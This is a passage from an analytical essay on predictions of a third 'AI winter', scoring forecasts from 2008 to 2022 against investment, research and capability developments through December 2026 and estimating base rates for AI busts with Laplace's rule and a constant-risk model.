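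The last and worst-timed example appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) asked whether a new winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype. Its reasons were technical. AI had largely failed to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic and had improved healthcare less than people expected. The paper suggested that learning from data might need a new scientific approach wherever conditions keep changing.

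### People who knew the history and expected no winter

Many people recounted the same two winters but reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2018, two months before Piekniewski's post, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dated the winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93 and judged that the third spring seemed "here to stay", though only "for time being". A University of Waterloo notice, *Is AI Headed For Another Winter?* (2019), suggested that times had changed because Facebook, Google and Microsoft now treated AI as a strategic priority.

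In 2019, Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI published *AI Winter Sets In*, which found little sign of an approaching winter despite its title. Some observers had worried that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, might cause a general loss of confidence because it had cost its parent company $570 million as of 2018. The article argued that AI was generating significant revenue and that researchers knew the faults of deep learning and were working on them. Revenue is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because companies were also earning and saving money with expert systems in 1986.

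*Can we avoid another “AI winter”?* (2020), an AIhub discussion among seven researchers, was more careful. Oskar von Stryk of Darmstadt separated three meanings of the word: a cooling of overheated expectations, a fall in funding and a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers chose funding, and would have taken a drop in government money as a serious sign. One reason he gave for optimism was that the technology had advanced since the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny, data were scarce and people often worked on problems closer to hobbies. Michael Littman of Brown University had become less worried because so many people now used AI, which he thought would prevent the worst outcomes. Sabine Hauert of Bristol pointed out that the group was probably biased.

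The members of that group also doubted that their colleagues remembered much. Hanson thought people's memories usually went back two to five years, and von Stryk had heard of doctoral students asking why they should look back more than five years.

Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester made the fullest case against a third winter in his lecture *The Third AI Summer*, which he gave on 10 February 2020 at the annual conference of the association that had held the 1984 panel. He gave a version of it the next year at a summer school in Taipei, when he was also a director at the National Science Foundation. In the slides for that version, he dated the winters to 1967–77 and 1988–2011, which together cover 35 of the 45 years from 1967 to 2011. His view of the past was much gloomier than that of most forecasters of a new winter, but he still concluded that there might not be a third.

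He gave three reasons. First, language had turned out to be surprisingly predictable, so a statistical system could write coherent prose. His example was a passage by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Second, deep learning could imitate human intelligence without resembling it, so its strangeness was no reason to expect failure. Third, it worked well enough to run powerful applications, for good or harm. DEC's managers could have made the third point about XCON. The point about language was new, because no earlier system had written prose like GPT-2's.

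### The claims side by side

| Date | Source | Claim | Main grounds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hendler | A winter will come unless people act | History of funding | The 2010s, according to Wikipedia |
| March 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* | The third spring looks here to stay | History, with growth in the field | None |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | A winter is almost certain and the signs are visible | Technical, with a cyclical prior | "Perhaps sooner rather than later" |
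| 2018 | Fournier-Viger | Disappointed investors could cut spending | Technical limits and investors' hopes | None |
| November 2018 | Mind Matters | AI may be headed for another winter | History, with a crash every decade | None |
| 2019 | *AI Winter Sets In* | There is little sign of a winter | Revenue and continuing research | None |
| December 2019 | Mind Matters | The end is near | Researchers' remarks on technical limits | "Near" |
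| December 2019 | Jang | The 1984 panel resembles the present | History | No forecast |
| January 2020 | BBC | Some researchers sense a plateau or an autumn | Mostly technical | None |
| March 2020 | AIhub | Wide use protects AI from the worst | Contrast with the 1980s | None |
| 2021 | Mitchell | Over-optimism can bring on a winter | History and psychology | No forecast |
| 2021 | Kautz | There might not be a third winter | Technical, set against the history | None |
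| October 2022 | *Ten Years after ImageNet* | Is a new winter coming? | Technical | None |

### Scoring the claims

Most of these entries cannot be judged right or wrong. Hendler, Fournier-Viger, Mitchell and Toosi's group gave warnings, and a warning isn't wrong just because the danger never arrives. Jang made no prediction. The entries from Mind Matters in 2018 and *Ten Years after ImageNet* are questions, which cannot be wrong. Kautz's "might not" cannot be wrong either, so he deserves credit more for his reasons than for his conclusion. A passage in IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* allows for both another winter and an "eternal summer", so nearly any outcome would fit it.

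The remaining claims are checkable against events up to December 2026, at least roughly.

| Claim | Investment | Research activity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski: companies are losing interest and scaling has stopped working | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Wrong |
| Mind Matters, 2019: the end is near | No clear claim | No clear claim | Wrong |
| BBC, Rieser: a feeling of plateau | No claim | No claim | Wrong, if she expected it to last |
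| *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*: the spring is here to stay | Right so far | Right so far | No clear claim |
| *AI Winter Sets In*: little sign of a winter | Right | Right | Right |

Private investment in AI fell by roughly a quarter in 2022, when funding for technology companies was falling generally. The drop was well short of the 50 percent that Michael and colleagues used to define a winter in their survey of language researchers, and by 2024 corporate investment had passed $252 billion, the figure Senator reports. Nobody in this collection forecast the sharp but brief dip of 2022.

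Submissions to NeurIPS, a convenient measure of research activity, grew from under 5,000 in 2018 to more than 20,000 in 2025. The increase shows that the field grew, but not whether any particular university found grants easier to get.

The clearest test of these forecasts is AI capability. In November 2026, AIhub, which had hosted the discussion of a coming winter, reported that Levent Alpöge had used an AI model to help produce a proof he had announced of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

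### Why cars were a poor guide

Piekniewski, Cummins, Fournier-Viger and Mitchell all used self-driving cars as evidence, and what they reported about the cars was mostly accurate. Any mistake they made was in treating one application as representative of the field.

In the AIhub discussion, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University explained the difference by drawing on a conversation with a colleague in industry. When Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers had 20 years of experience with speech and could add the new method to software that already worked. A company that took up self-driving cars had neither the experience nor the software. The colleague worried about whether corporate funding would last long enough for such projects to succeed.

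Errors are also far more dangerous on the road. If a program correctly recognises 999 pedestrians in 1,000, a car that passes 500 a day will miss one every two days on average, and nobody would allow it on the street. A program that drafts letters with one bad sentence in 1,000 would be an excellent product, because a person can correct the draft. Progress that is far too slow for cars may therefore be fast enough for many other uses.

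Language models were improving during these years but attracted much less attention. Piekniewski described OpenAI as "rather quiet" in May 2018. Two weeks later the company published the first of its GPT models. It announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020, two years after Piekniewski's post. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and could attempt tasks such as translation or arithmetic when given only a few examples in its instructions.

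Piekniewski had been right that larger networks need far more data, but he overlooked unlabeled text. A language model trains by predicting the next word of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answer and nobody has to label it. The web held an enormous amount of such text. His measure of progress, accuracy on ImageNet, was also misleading. Once a network classifies nearly every ImageNet picture correctly, a network 1,000 times larger can hardly score any better, whatever else it may be able to do.

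The BBC's interviewees had less excuse, since GPT-2 was almost a year old. Yet the article's list of what machines had mastered includes Go and recognising faces, tumours and animals, but not writing. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook told the reporter that more data and computing had brought impressive advances but would not suit every problem. This was reasonable, and still is, but a reader in 2020 would not have guessed from it how much further the approach would go.

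### What the cautious got right

The self-driving car industry went through a bust. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint venture, in October 2022. The shutdown was the loss of corporate patience that Dietterich's colleague had feared. Other companies kept going, and Waymo had begun carrying paying passengers without a driver in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Fournier-Viger's warning about disappointed investors came true for many of the firms he had in mind, while funding for the rest of AI kept growing. The conventional story of two general winters doesn't account well for a local bust like this, although the machine translation cuts of the 1960s were similar.

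Some of the researchers who expected no winter reasoned better than others. Hanson cited two changes since the 1980s, in the amount of data and the size of the networks, and both turned out to matter. Carles Sierra, a Spanish researcher in the same discussion, argued that European legislators, at least, did not expect a winter, because they would not bother to regulate something irrelevant. But their interest in regulation shows only that AI was important in 2020. The optimists' record may look good partly because most of them made their predictions during a boom, when "no winter yet" was the safest short-term forecast.

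### What this record cannot show

These claims can't give a reliable success rate. We know of them because a post went viral, a well-known outlet asked the question or the speaker won an award, and many less publicized predictions have surely been lost. The 2014 article on Wikipedia records one from the early 1990s. Some researchers feared that publicity for Cog, a robot that its promoters said would match the intelligence of a two-year-old, might bring on a winter when the robot disappointed people. According to the article, which gives no source for this, interest in AI grew instead.

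The claims also depend on one another. The Mind Matters writer cites Cummins, AIhub recommends Kautz's lecture, and four of the pessimists rely on the same cars as evidence. Even if the three mistaken claims in the scoring table were independent, they would prove little, because forecasters who were right half the time would get all three wrong one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125).

A forecast without a deadline can never be shown to be wrong. If investment collapses in 2027, Piekniewski's "almost certain" forecast will have come true after nine years, and anyone who followed his advice in the meantime would have missed most of the boom. The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues did set a time limit, so the respondents who expected a winter in language research within ten years will have been wrong if none comes by 2032.

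## 2023 to December 2026: the story in the language model boom

Researchers kept telling the winter story after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some drew lessons from it about how the field should behave. Others, including several newspaper columnists, used it to ask whether the new boom was about to end. A few of their predictions had dates or clear definitions and can be checked against events up to December 2026.

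### Expert systems and language models

Senator's paper comparing the present boom with the 1980s is one of the most detailed uses of the story by a researcher. He wrote it soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. His short history repeats the two-winter account and does not discuss Haigh's objection to the first winter. The omission matters little because he compares the present with the expert systems boom, and Haigh accepts that a bust followed it.

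Senator measured how far language models dominate research by counting the papers at a leading annual AI conference with "Large Language Model" or "LLM" in their titles. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Timing explains part of the jump, since authors had to submit the 2023 papers before ChatGPT existed. His count for expert systems was eight titles in 1980, the conference's first year, and nine in 1982.

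He concludes that interest in language models far exceeds the earlier enthusiasm, and in raw numbers it does. But he gives no totals, and the early conferences were much smaller, so eight titles in 1980 may have been as large a share of the programme as 264 in 2025. Counting titles also misses many papers, since only four of the 23 that described applications in 1982 had "expert" in the title. Practical use has come later than research. Language models first appeared at the sister conference for working applications in 2025, when four of the nine papers on deployed systems had them in their titles.

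Senator treats expert systems and language models as ways of capturing knowledge. Engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, while a language model learns from text on the internet. The model's knowledge is much broader, but nobody has checked it, and people can't easily inspect it because it is stored in a huge number of weights. The hardware differs too. Lisp machines were few and went mainly to research laboratories. Some of the world's richest companies now make AI chips, and these work alongside ordinary computing equipment.

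He also explains why companies that sold tools for building expert systems failed. Their products contained no industry knowledge, and customers wanted systems that already had it, because collecting it was the main expense. A language model comes with extensive general knowledge, which removes part of this expense, though a company still has to connect the model to its own records and procedures.

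Senator quotes two figures on adoption that seem to conflict. According to Stanford's AI Index, 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one function. According to a project at MIT, 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) are failing. Both could be true, since a firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts as a user even if its more ambitious pilot fails. The MIT figure depends heavily on how the project defined failure, which Senator does not say.

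### How Senator expects the boom to end

Senator thinks, and hopes, that the most likely outcome is a slow deflation he calls realism, in which language models become one tool among many and researchers move on to new ideas. He does not rule out that ever larger models will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but he notes that GPT-5 made this look less likely.

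He also describes a winter that begins with a disaster. Companies racing to be first release a system whose risks they do not understand, and it causes many deaths or large financial losses. Governments respond with sweeping regulation, and funding dries up for both applications and research. Nothing like this happened in the 1970s or 1980s. Winters are usually blamed on AI that disappointed people, whereas this one could be caused by a powerful system that had disappointed no one.

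In his abstract, Senator aims to project what may follow "when the current enthusiasm wanes". He assumes a decline here, although one of his three endings is an explosion, in which events justify the enthusiasm. He dates none of them, so his paper is more useful as a guide to what a decline might look like than as a forecast of one.

His main advice is that researchers should restrain their claims even when a breakthrough excites them. He blames the second winter on excitement that overrode careful analysis. But speakers at the 1984 panel gave similar advice, and the bust came anyway. One of the causes he cites, the arrival of cheaper general-purpose workstations, also had little to do with researchers' promises. His other recommendations are easier to act on. Builders should start from a business problem, not from a technique, and they should expect AI to work as a component of something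 larger. Rule-based programming survived this way, as a feature of Oracle's databases.

Stuart Russell, the textbook author, has also drawn on the 1980s to warn about investors. The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* reports that he told the Financial Times they could all "run for the exits" if progress lost momentum. He recalled that the systems of the 1980s made no money and that their builders found too few valuable uses for them. This fairly describes many smaller projects, but it is too sweeping for the whole decade, since DEC claimed large savings from XCON. Russell's warning depends on a slowdown, so it implies that technical progress would protect the boom.

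### The cost of caution

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which held the 1984 panel under an earlier name, published a report on the future of AI research. Its president had recruited 24 experienced researchers for the report, including Russell, Kautz, Wooldridge and Dietterich. In the chapter on ethics and safety, AAAI (2025) attributes several winters to over-promising. It says the winters taught researchers to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

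If this is right, the advice to restrain claims has a drawback that Senator does not consider. The chapter says that some questions that used to seem futuristic, such as how to make an AI system do what people really want, are now practical. Researchers who had avoided these questions for fear of sounding like the optimists of the 1960s had less time to work on them. The chapter presents this as the field's recollection and does not measure it, but it describes inherited memory changing behaviour more directly than anything in the surveys.

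### What the AAAI survey asked

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired the report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Its history opens with a strong version of the cyclical prior, that "All hype bubbles eventually burst" because hype by its nature goes beyond reality. That makes the claim nearly true by definition, but it leaves open what bursting involves. Expectations can fall without anyone cutting a budget, and reality can catch up with expectations that were only premature.

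The chapter also uses the hype cycle, a model from the consultancy Gartner in which a technology passes through a peak of inflated expectations and a trough of disillusionment before people learn to use it productively. Gartner estimated in November 2024 that generative AI had just passed its peak. Senator, using the same model the following year, thought it was still approaching the peak. Because informed users can disagree this much about where a technology is in the cycle, the model is a poor way to date a bust.

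For the report, the association surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About a fifth were from students. Two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a corporate research group, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 36 percent, about 171 people, answered those on hype.

Of those who answered one question, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of research and development. They numbered about 135, or 28 percent of the whole sample. People who chose this topic were probably more worried about hype than those who skipped it, and the chapter warns about this bias. The chapter interprets the answers as evidence that perception is overblown, but someone who thought that the public underrated AI would also have disagreed with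 the statement.

The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", assumes both a mismatch and some harm, so the 90 percent who named a form of harm are weak evidence of how many would have raised the problem themselves. Their choices are more informative. Of all respondents, 74 percent said hype was steering research, 12 percent said theoretical work was suffering, and 4 percent said fewer students wanted an academic career.

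Most respondents also supported a public collection of predictions about AI's capabilities, with regular checks on their accuracy. The size of the majority is uncertain because the chapter gives a total of 59 percent, but the 40 percent who agreed and the 29 percent who strongly agreed add up to 69 percent. Such a collection would help with the undated forecasts of the previous decade.

The survey's best-known result concerns scaling, which means improving AI by building larger systems with more data and computing power. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 percent of the 475 researchers thought that scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, not just language models. The 76 percent may also be a share of fewer than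 475 people, since between a third and just over half of the respondents answered on the other topics.

The survey had no questions about whether, when or by how much funding would fall, so it doesn't measure how many researchers expect a winter. A researcher could believe that scaling will never produce AGI but that language models will earn good profits for decades, or that scaling needs only one more idea to succeed. The questions on hype also didn't cover what respondents knew about earlier winters, so the answers can't show whether the inherited story influenced them.

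### Predictions after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users found it disappointing. Columnists soon wrote about winters and crashes, but they used these words for different events.

Lee (2025), in *Is an AI winter finally upon us?*, recalled telling investors at the beginning of the year to brace for an AI winter in 2025. He meant a slowdown in tangible progress, not necessarily in investment. GPT-5's reception made him ask whether this winter had arrived. His forecast deserves credit for being specific about the kind of winter and the year, but it was wrong. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, a month before his column. A product can also disappoint users who expected too much of it, even while the technology improves at its usual pace.

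In *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, Michael Hiltzik (2025) of the Los Angeles Times warned of a financial crash. He called GPT-5 a bust and said that the perception of AI's relentless advance had ended the day it was released. No crash followed that year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at about 6,370 on 21 August 2025, when the column appeared, and at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, even after falling that autumn. Some shares did worse. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, was worth more than $4 trillion when the column appeared and $3.6 trillion in November 2026. Hiltzik was right about Nvidia in the end, but he was more than a year early, and its shares rose a long way before they fell.

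Two other writers rejected the winter comparison. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, repeated the story of two crashes but argued that even the worst outcome of a burst bubble would be milder than a winter. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, called the mood in October 2025 a cold snap instead. Both have been right so far that there is no general winter, though "cold snap" is too vague to test.

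Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported in August that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and had also told them to expect his company to spend trillions of dollars. The winter story treats these views as opposites, but a technology can deserve enormous investment even if many investors pay too much. Altman did stand to gain from the second statement.

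### What AI systems did in 2026

In autumn 2026, two independent research groups published evidence of rapid progress, not the slowdown Lee had expected.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

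The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. The slower period includes the months when Lee was looking for a slowdown, so progress sped up after the disappointment over GPT-5.

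Models performed much less impressively when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

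The two Epoch AI results are consistent if models improve fastest where success is easy to define. A FrontierMath problem has one correct answer, while writing a useful report requires judging which findings matter to the reader. The November result also measures performance at only one point in time. A model at 65 percent of an employee's standard could be improving quickly or not at all, so the result isn't evidence of a plateau without an earlier score for comparison.

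It does help explain why investors and mathematicians could look at the same models and reach different conclusions. A mathematician with a hard, well-defined problem may already have a superb tool, while a company that hoped to hand over an analyst's whole job still needs someone to check the work, which limits what it will pay for the model.

### Shares and listings in autumn 2026

Shares in many AI companies fell heavily during the same months. In the last week of October, Google's parent company Alphabet fell 13 percent in a day and the chipmaker Intel fell 29 percent, the worst daily fall on record for each, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026).

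Neither fall happened because AI had stopped working. Growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using its AI mode to ask questions. Intel expected weak personal computer sales because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had also fallen sharply.

Three weeks later, Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared the year's share price falls with those of 2000, when the boom in internet shares ended. He chose well-known technology companies that traded in both periods and measured each fall from the share's high. The 2026 figures run to late November.

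| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The simple averages are strikingly close, at 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026, but they cover a small selection of companies that leaves out all the internet firms that went bankrupt after 2000. Mackintosh also points to a large difference. The earlier bust led to a recession and a second deep fall in 2001, and nobody yet knew whether the same would happen again. His precedent is a bust in internet shares, so a forecaster who starts from it has a different reference class from one who starts from the AI winters.

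The economist Dean Baker (2026) was more certain. He argued in *The AI Bubble* on 23 November that the bubble was deflating fast and that this was good news, because a bubble directs money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts. He expected pension funds and ordinary savers to suffer too. His argument is about how society spends its money, and it would hold even if the models kept improving, as long as investors had paid more for them than they could return.

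Yet companies were raising more money than ever. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The rocket company SpaceX had raised about $75 billion in June and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix $26.5 billion in July, so the three largest share offerings of this kind in history took place within six months.

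Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on 30 November and that Alphabet's rose 7 percent after analysts praised its newest model. The S&P 500 still lost about 2.6 percent over the month.

Another sell-off followed on 4 December. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about chips reaching China. Investors were also worried about OpenAI, whose revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Shares in the cloud company Oracle fell to their lowest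 price in more than three years.

The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the news about OpenAI's targets to unnamed people who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal. The news still moved prices sharply. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent in one day's trading in Tokyo. AP described the underlying concern as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. Most American shares outside technology were rising when AP published its report, so investors were leaving AI companies more than the stock market as a whole.

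Whether this was already a winter depends on the definition. Under the one in Michael and colleagues' survey, funding and job opportunities would both have to halve. Several AI-related shares had fallen that far by November 2026, but share prices reflect what investors pay one another for existing stakes, and new funding for AI companies was still at a record.

### Share prices as evidence about progress

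In November 2026 an investor could reasonably fear a crash while a researcher reasonably expected the models to go on improving quickly.

A crash in AI shares is weak evidence about the technology, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone put the chance of a capability plateau that year at 20 percent. Suppose also that AI shares had a 50 percent chance of halving if a plateau came, and a 30 percent chance if it did not, since high interest rates, debt or competition could bring them down anyway. If the shares then halved, this person should raise the estimate of a plateau to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 29 percent. With any similar numbers, the fall would change the estimate only slightly, and direct tests of the models would be much stronger evidence.

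Technical progress does equally little to protect investors. When several companies improve their models at once, competition can pass most of the benefit to customers as lower prices. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn after what Xinhua called a muted response to its newest model, while a filing by Anthropic before its share sale showed soaring revenue, according to Lang and Uberti. That looks more like customers choosing between suppliers than giving up on AI, although two companies' figures are too few to be sure. Alphabet's bad week in October shows that a useful AI product can reduce the profits of the company that makes it.

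The two can still affect each other over time. Training large models is expensive, so a crash that cut off new money would eventually slow the companies that depend on it. Anthropic, with $81.3 billion from its share sale, could keep training through a long slump, but a data centre company that has to borrow for each new building could not keep building.

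## Counting the cases: what base rate the history supports

The evidence available in December 2026 included share prices, tests of the models, and the AI winter story's record of how earlier booms ended. A forecaster can estimate a base rate from that record, but the result varies widely depending on which episodes are counted.

### What Muehlhauser found in the old forecasts

Muehlhauser began his 2016 study with a version of the same inference. He had come across the view that because AI has been over-hyped repeatedly, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. To check it, he read or skimmed several histories of the field, then tracked down many published predictions and read them in their original context. He also tried to work out how he would have reacted to the hype as a forecaster at the time.

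He concluded that the two waves of hype were about different things. Between 1956 and 1973, some leading researchers expected machines with general, human-level intelligence within a few decades. In the early 1980s, people were mostly excited about expert systems that would make money on narrow tasks. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. They had little to do with expert systems. A 1984 Fortune article that he quotes reported that Minsky and Schank thought expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. (The article may also help explain why later accounts put Minsky on the panel in Austin.)

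This leaves one past wave for estimating how often forecasts of human-level AI come too early, and another for estimating how often commercial AI disappoints its investors. The present boom includes promises of both kinds, so each earlier wave resembles only part of it.

Muehlhauser also found that some of the best-known evidence of early hype is weaker than it looks. Besides the Life magazine quotation that Minsky denied, he examined Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was discussing the division of labour, and in the same passage he wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as some manual work, control of machinery and face-to-face services. He meant that employers would use machines where they most outperformed people, and people where machines outperformed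 them least. Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

Other predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 people would build a machine that could set off an explosive development in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

The early optimism had its doubters. John Pierce, who later led the ALPAC committee, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel discussion in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been swept up in the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He recognises that this is easy to think with hindsight,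 but if he is right, a careful look at the technology could have corrected the early hype without any past booms to learn from.

Muehlhauser did not collect funding figures, so his study doesn't show how often sponsors withdraw. His findings are a good reason to distrust confident dates for human-level AI, though he warns that the forecasts he had were not very diverse. About 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

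### Counting by boom

On the two-winter account there have been two completed booms, and both ended in a bust. The raw frequency is 100 percent, which would make the next bust certain on the strength of two cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this. Suppose that, before looking at any cases, a forecaster considers every possible bust rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If s of n booms then end in a bust, the probability that the next one will is

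(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With two busts in two booms, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/4 probability that the next boom will end in a bust. If Haigh is right that there was no first winter, there has been one completed boom and one bust, and the rule gives 2/3.

The rule also shows how little two cases can establish. After two busts in two booms, the probability that the true rate is below x is x³. Setting x³ equal to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.29 to 0.99. The history is therefore compatible with three booms in ten ending badly and with nearly all of them doing so. Much of the 3/4 also comes from the starting assumption, since the rule gives 1/2 with no cases at all.

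A more basic problem is that the estimate counts only completed booms. People usually decide that a boom is over because funding has fallen, so a completed boom without a bust is almost impossible by definition. It is like estimating how deadly an illness is by studying only the patients who have died. The count also leaves out the present boom, which has lasted about 14 years, and the estimate gives no date for a bust.

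### Counting by year

A count of years includes the present boom and gives the estimate a date. Suppose that in every boom year there is the same small risk that a bust begins, regardless of what happened before. If k busts began in T boom years, the estimated risk is k/T per year, and the probability that at least one begins in the next five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5k/T),

where e is about 2.718 and e^(−5k/T) is the probability of getting through five years without one.

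On the two-winter account, the boom years run from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 to 2026. Two busts began in those 18 + 7 + 14 = 39 years. If that rate is constant, the chance that a bust begins within five years of a boom year is 1 − e^(−10/39), or about 23 percent. On Haigh's reading, the first boom lasted from 1956 to 1987, so there was one bust in 31 + 14 = 45 boom years, and the chance is about 11 percent.

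Someone could also count smaller setbacks. A widely copied online list has nine of them, including the machine translation cuts of 1966, the Lighthill report and the collapse of the market for Lisp machines. Spread over the 70 years since 1956, they give about 47 percent.

| What is counted | Onsets (k) | Years (T) | Chance within five years | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both winters | 2 | 39 | 23% | 3% to 60% |
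| The 1980s bust only | 1 | 45 | 11% | Under 1% to 46% |
| Nine smaller episodes | 9 | 70 | 47% | 25% to 70% |

The last column shows how far chance alone could have distorted each estimate. Two winters began in 39 boom years. If the expected number of onsets in that time were 0.24, two or more would still occur 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 7.22, two or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. Substituting these two values for k in the formula gives a range of 3 to 60 percent. Allowing for disagreement about the dates would widen the range.

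That disagreement changes the base rate. If all 70 years since 1956 count as years in which a bust could have begun, the same two onsets give 13 percent instead of 23. But including 1990 makes little sense, since much of the funding had already gone by then.

The assumption of constant risk is hard to check. At a rate of two winters in 39 years of boom, a boom has a 49 percent chance of lasting at least 14 years, so the length of the present one is unremarkable. But three booms, lasting 18 years, seven years and 14 years so far, are too few to show whether booms become more likely to end as they age.

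The nine smaller episodes clearly violate the assumption of independence. Five fall between 1966 and 1975, and the other four between 1987 and the 1990s. Several are parts of one event, such as the failure of the Lisp machine makers and the abandonment of expert systems. At a steady rate of nine in 70 years, the chance of none between 2000 and 2026 would be about 4 percent. Either the risk has changed or the people who maintain the list have stopped adding local busts, such as the one in self-driving cars. The 47 percent is best read as a rough chance that some part of AI will suffer a serious setback, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a general winter.

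At the two-winter rate, the probability of a bust reaches 3/4 only after 27 years. The same history can therefore support both one person's claim that the boom will probably end in a bust and another's that a bust in the next five years is unlikely.

A base rate can also use units other than years. The blog Cold Takes describes a comparable exercise that used sparse history to estimate when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive. The calculation includes how many years people have been trying, how many researchers they have employed and how much computing they have used. Its central estimates were a probability of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. A forecaster of busts could similarly count dollars invested. Most of the investment in AI's history has come since 2021, so the risk per dollar would look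 tiny, but the history doesn't show which unit is right.

All these rates concern money. A forecaster who wants a base rate for capability plateaus would need a separate count, based on records of what AI systems could do.

### The reference class problem

The three estimates in the table differ mainly because they use different reference classes. Any single event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, smokers, runners and 60-year-old women have different death rates. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three classes, but very few other people do.

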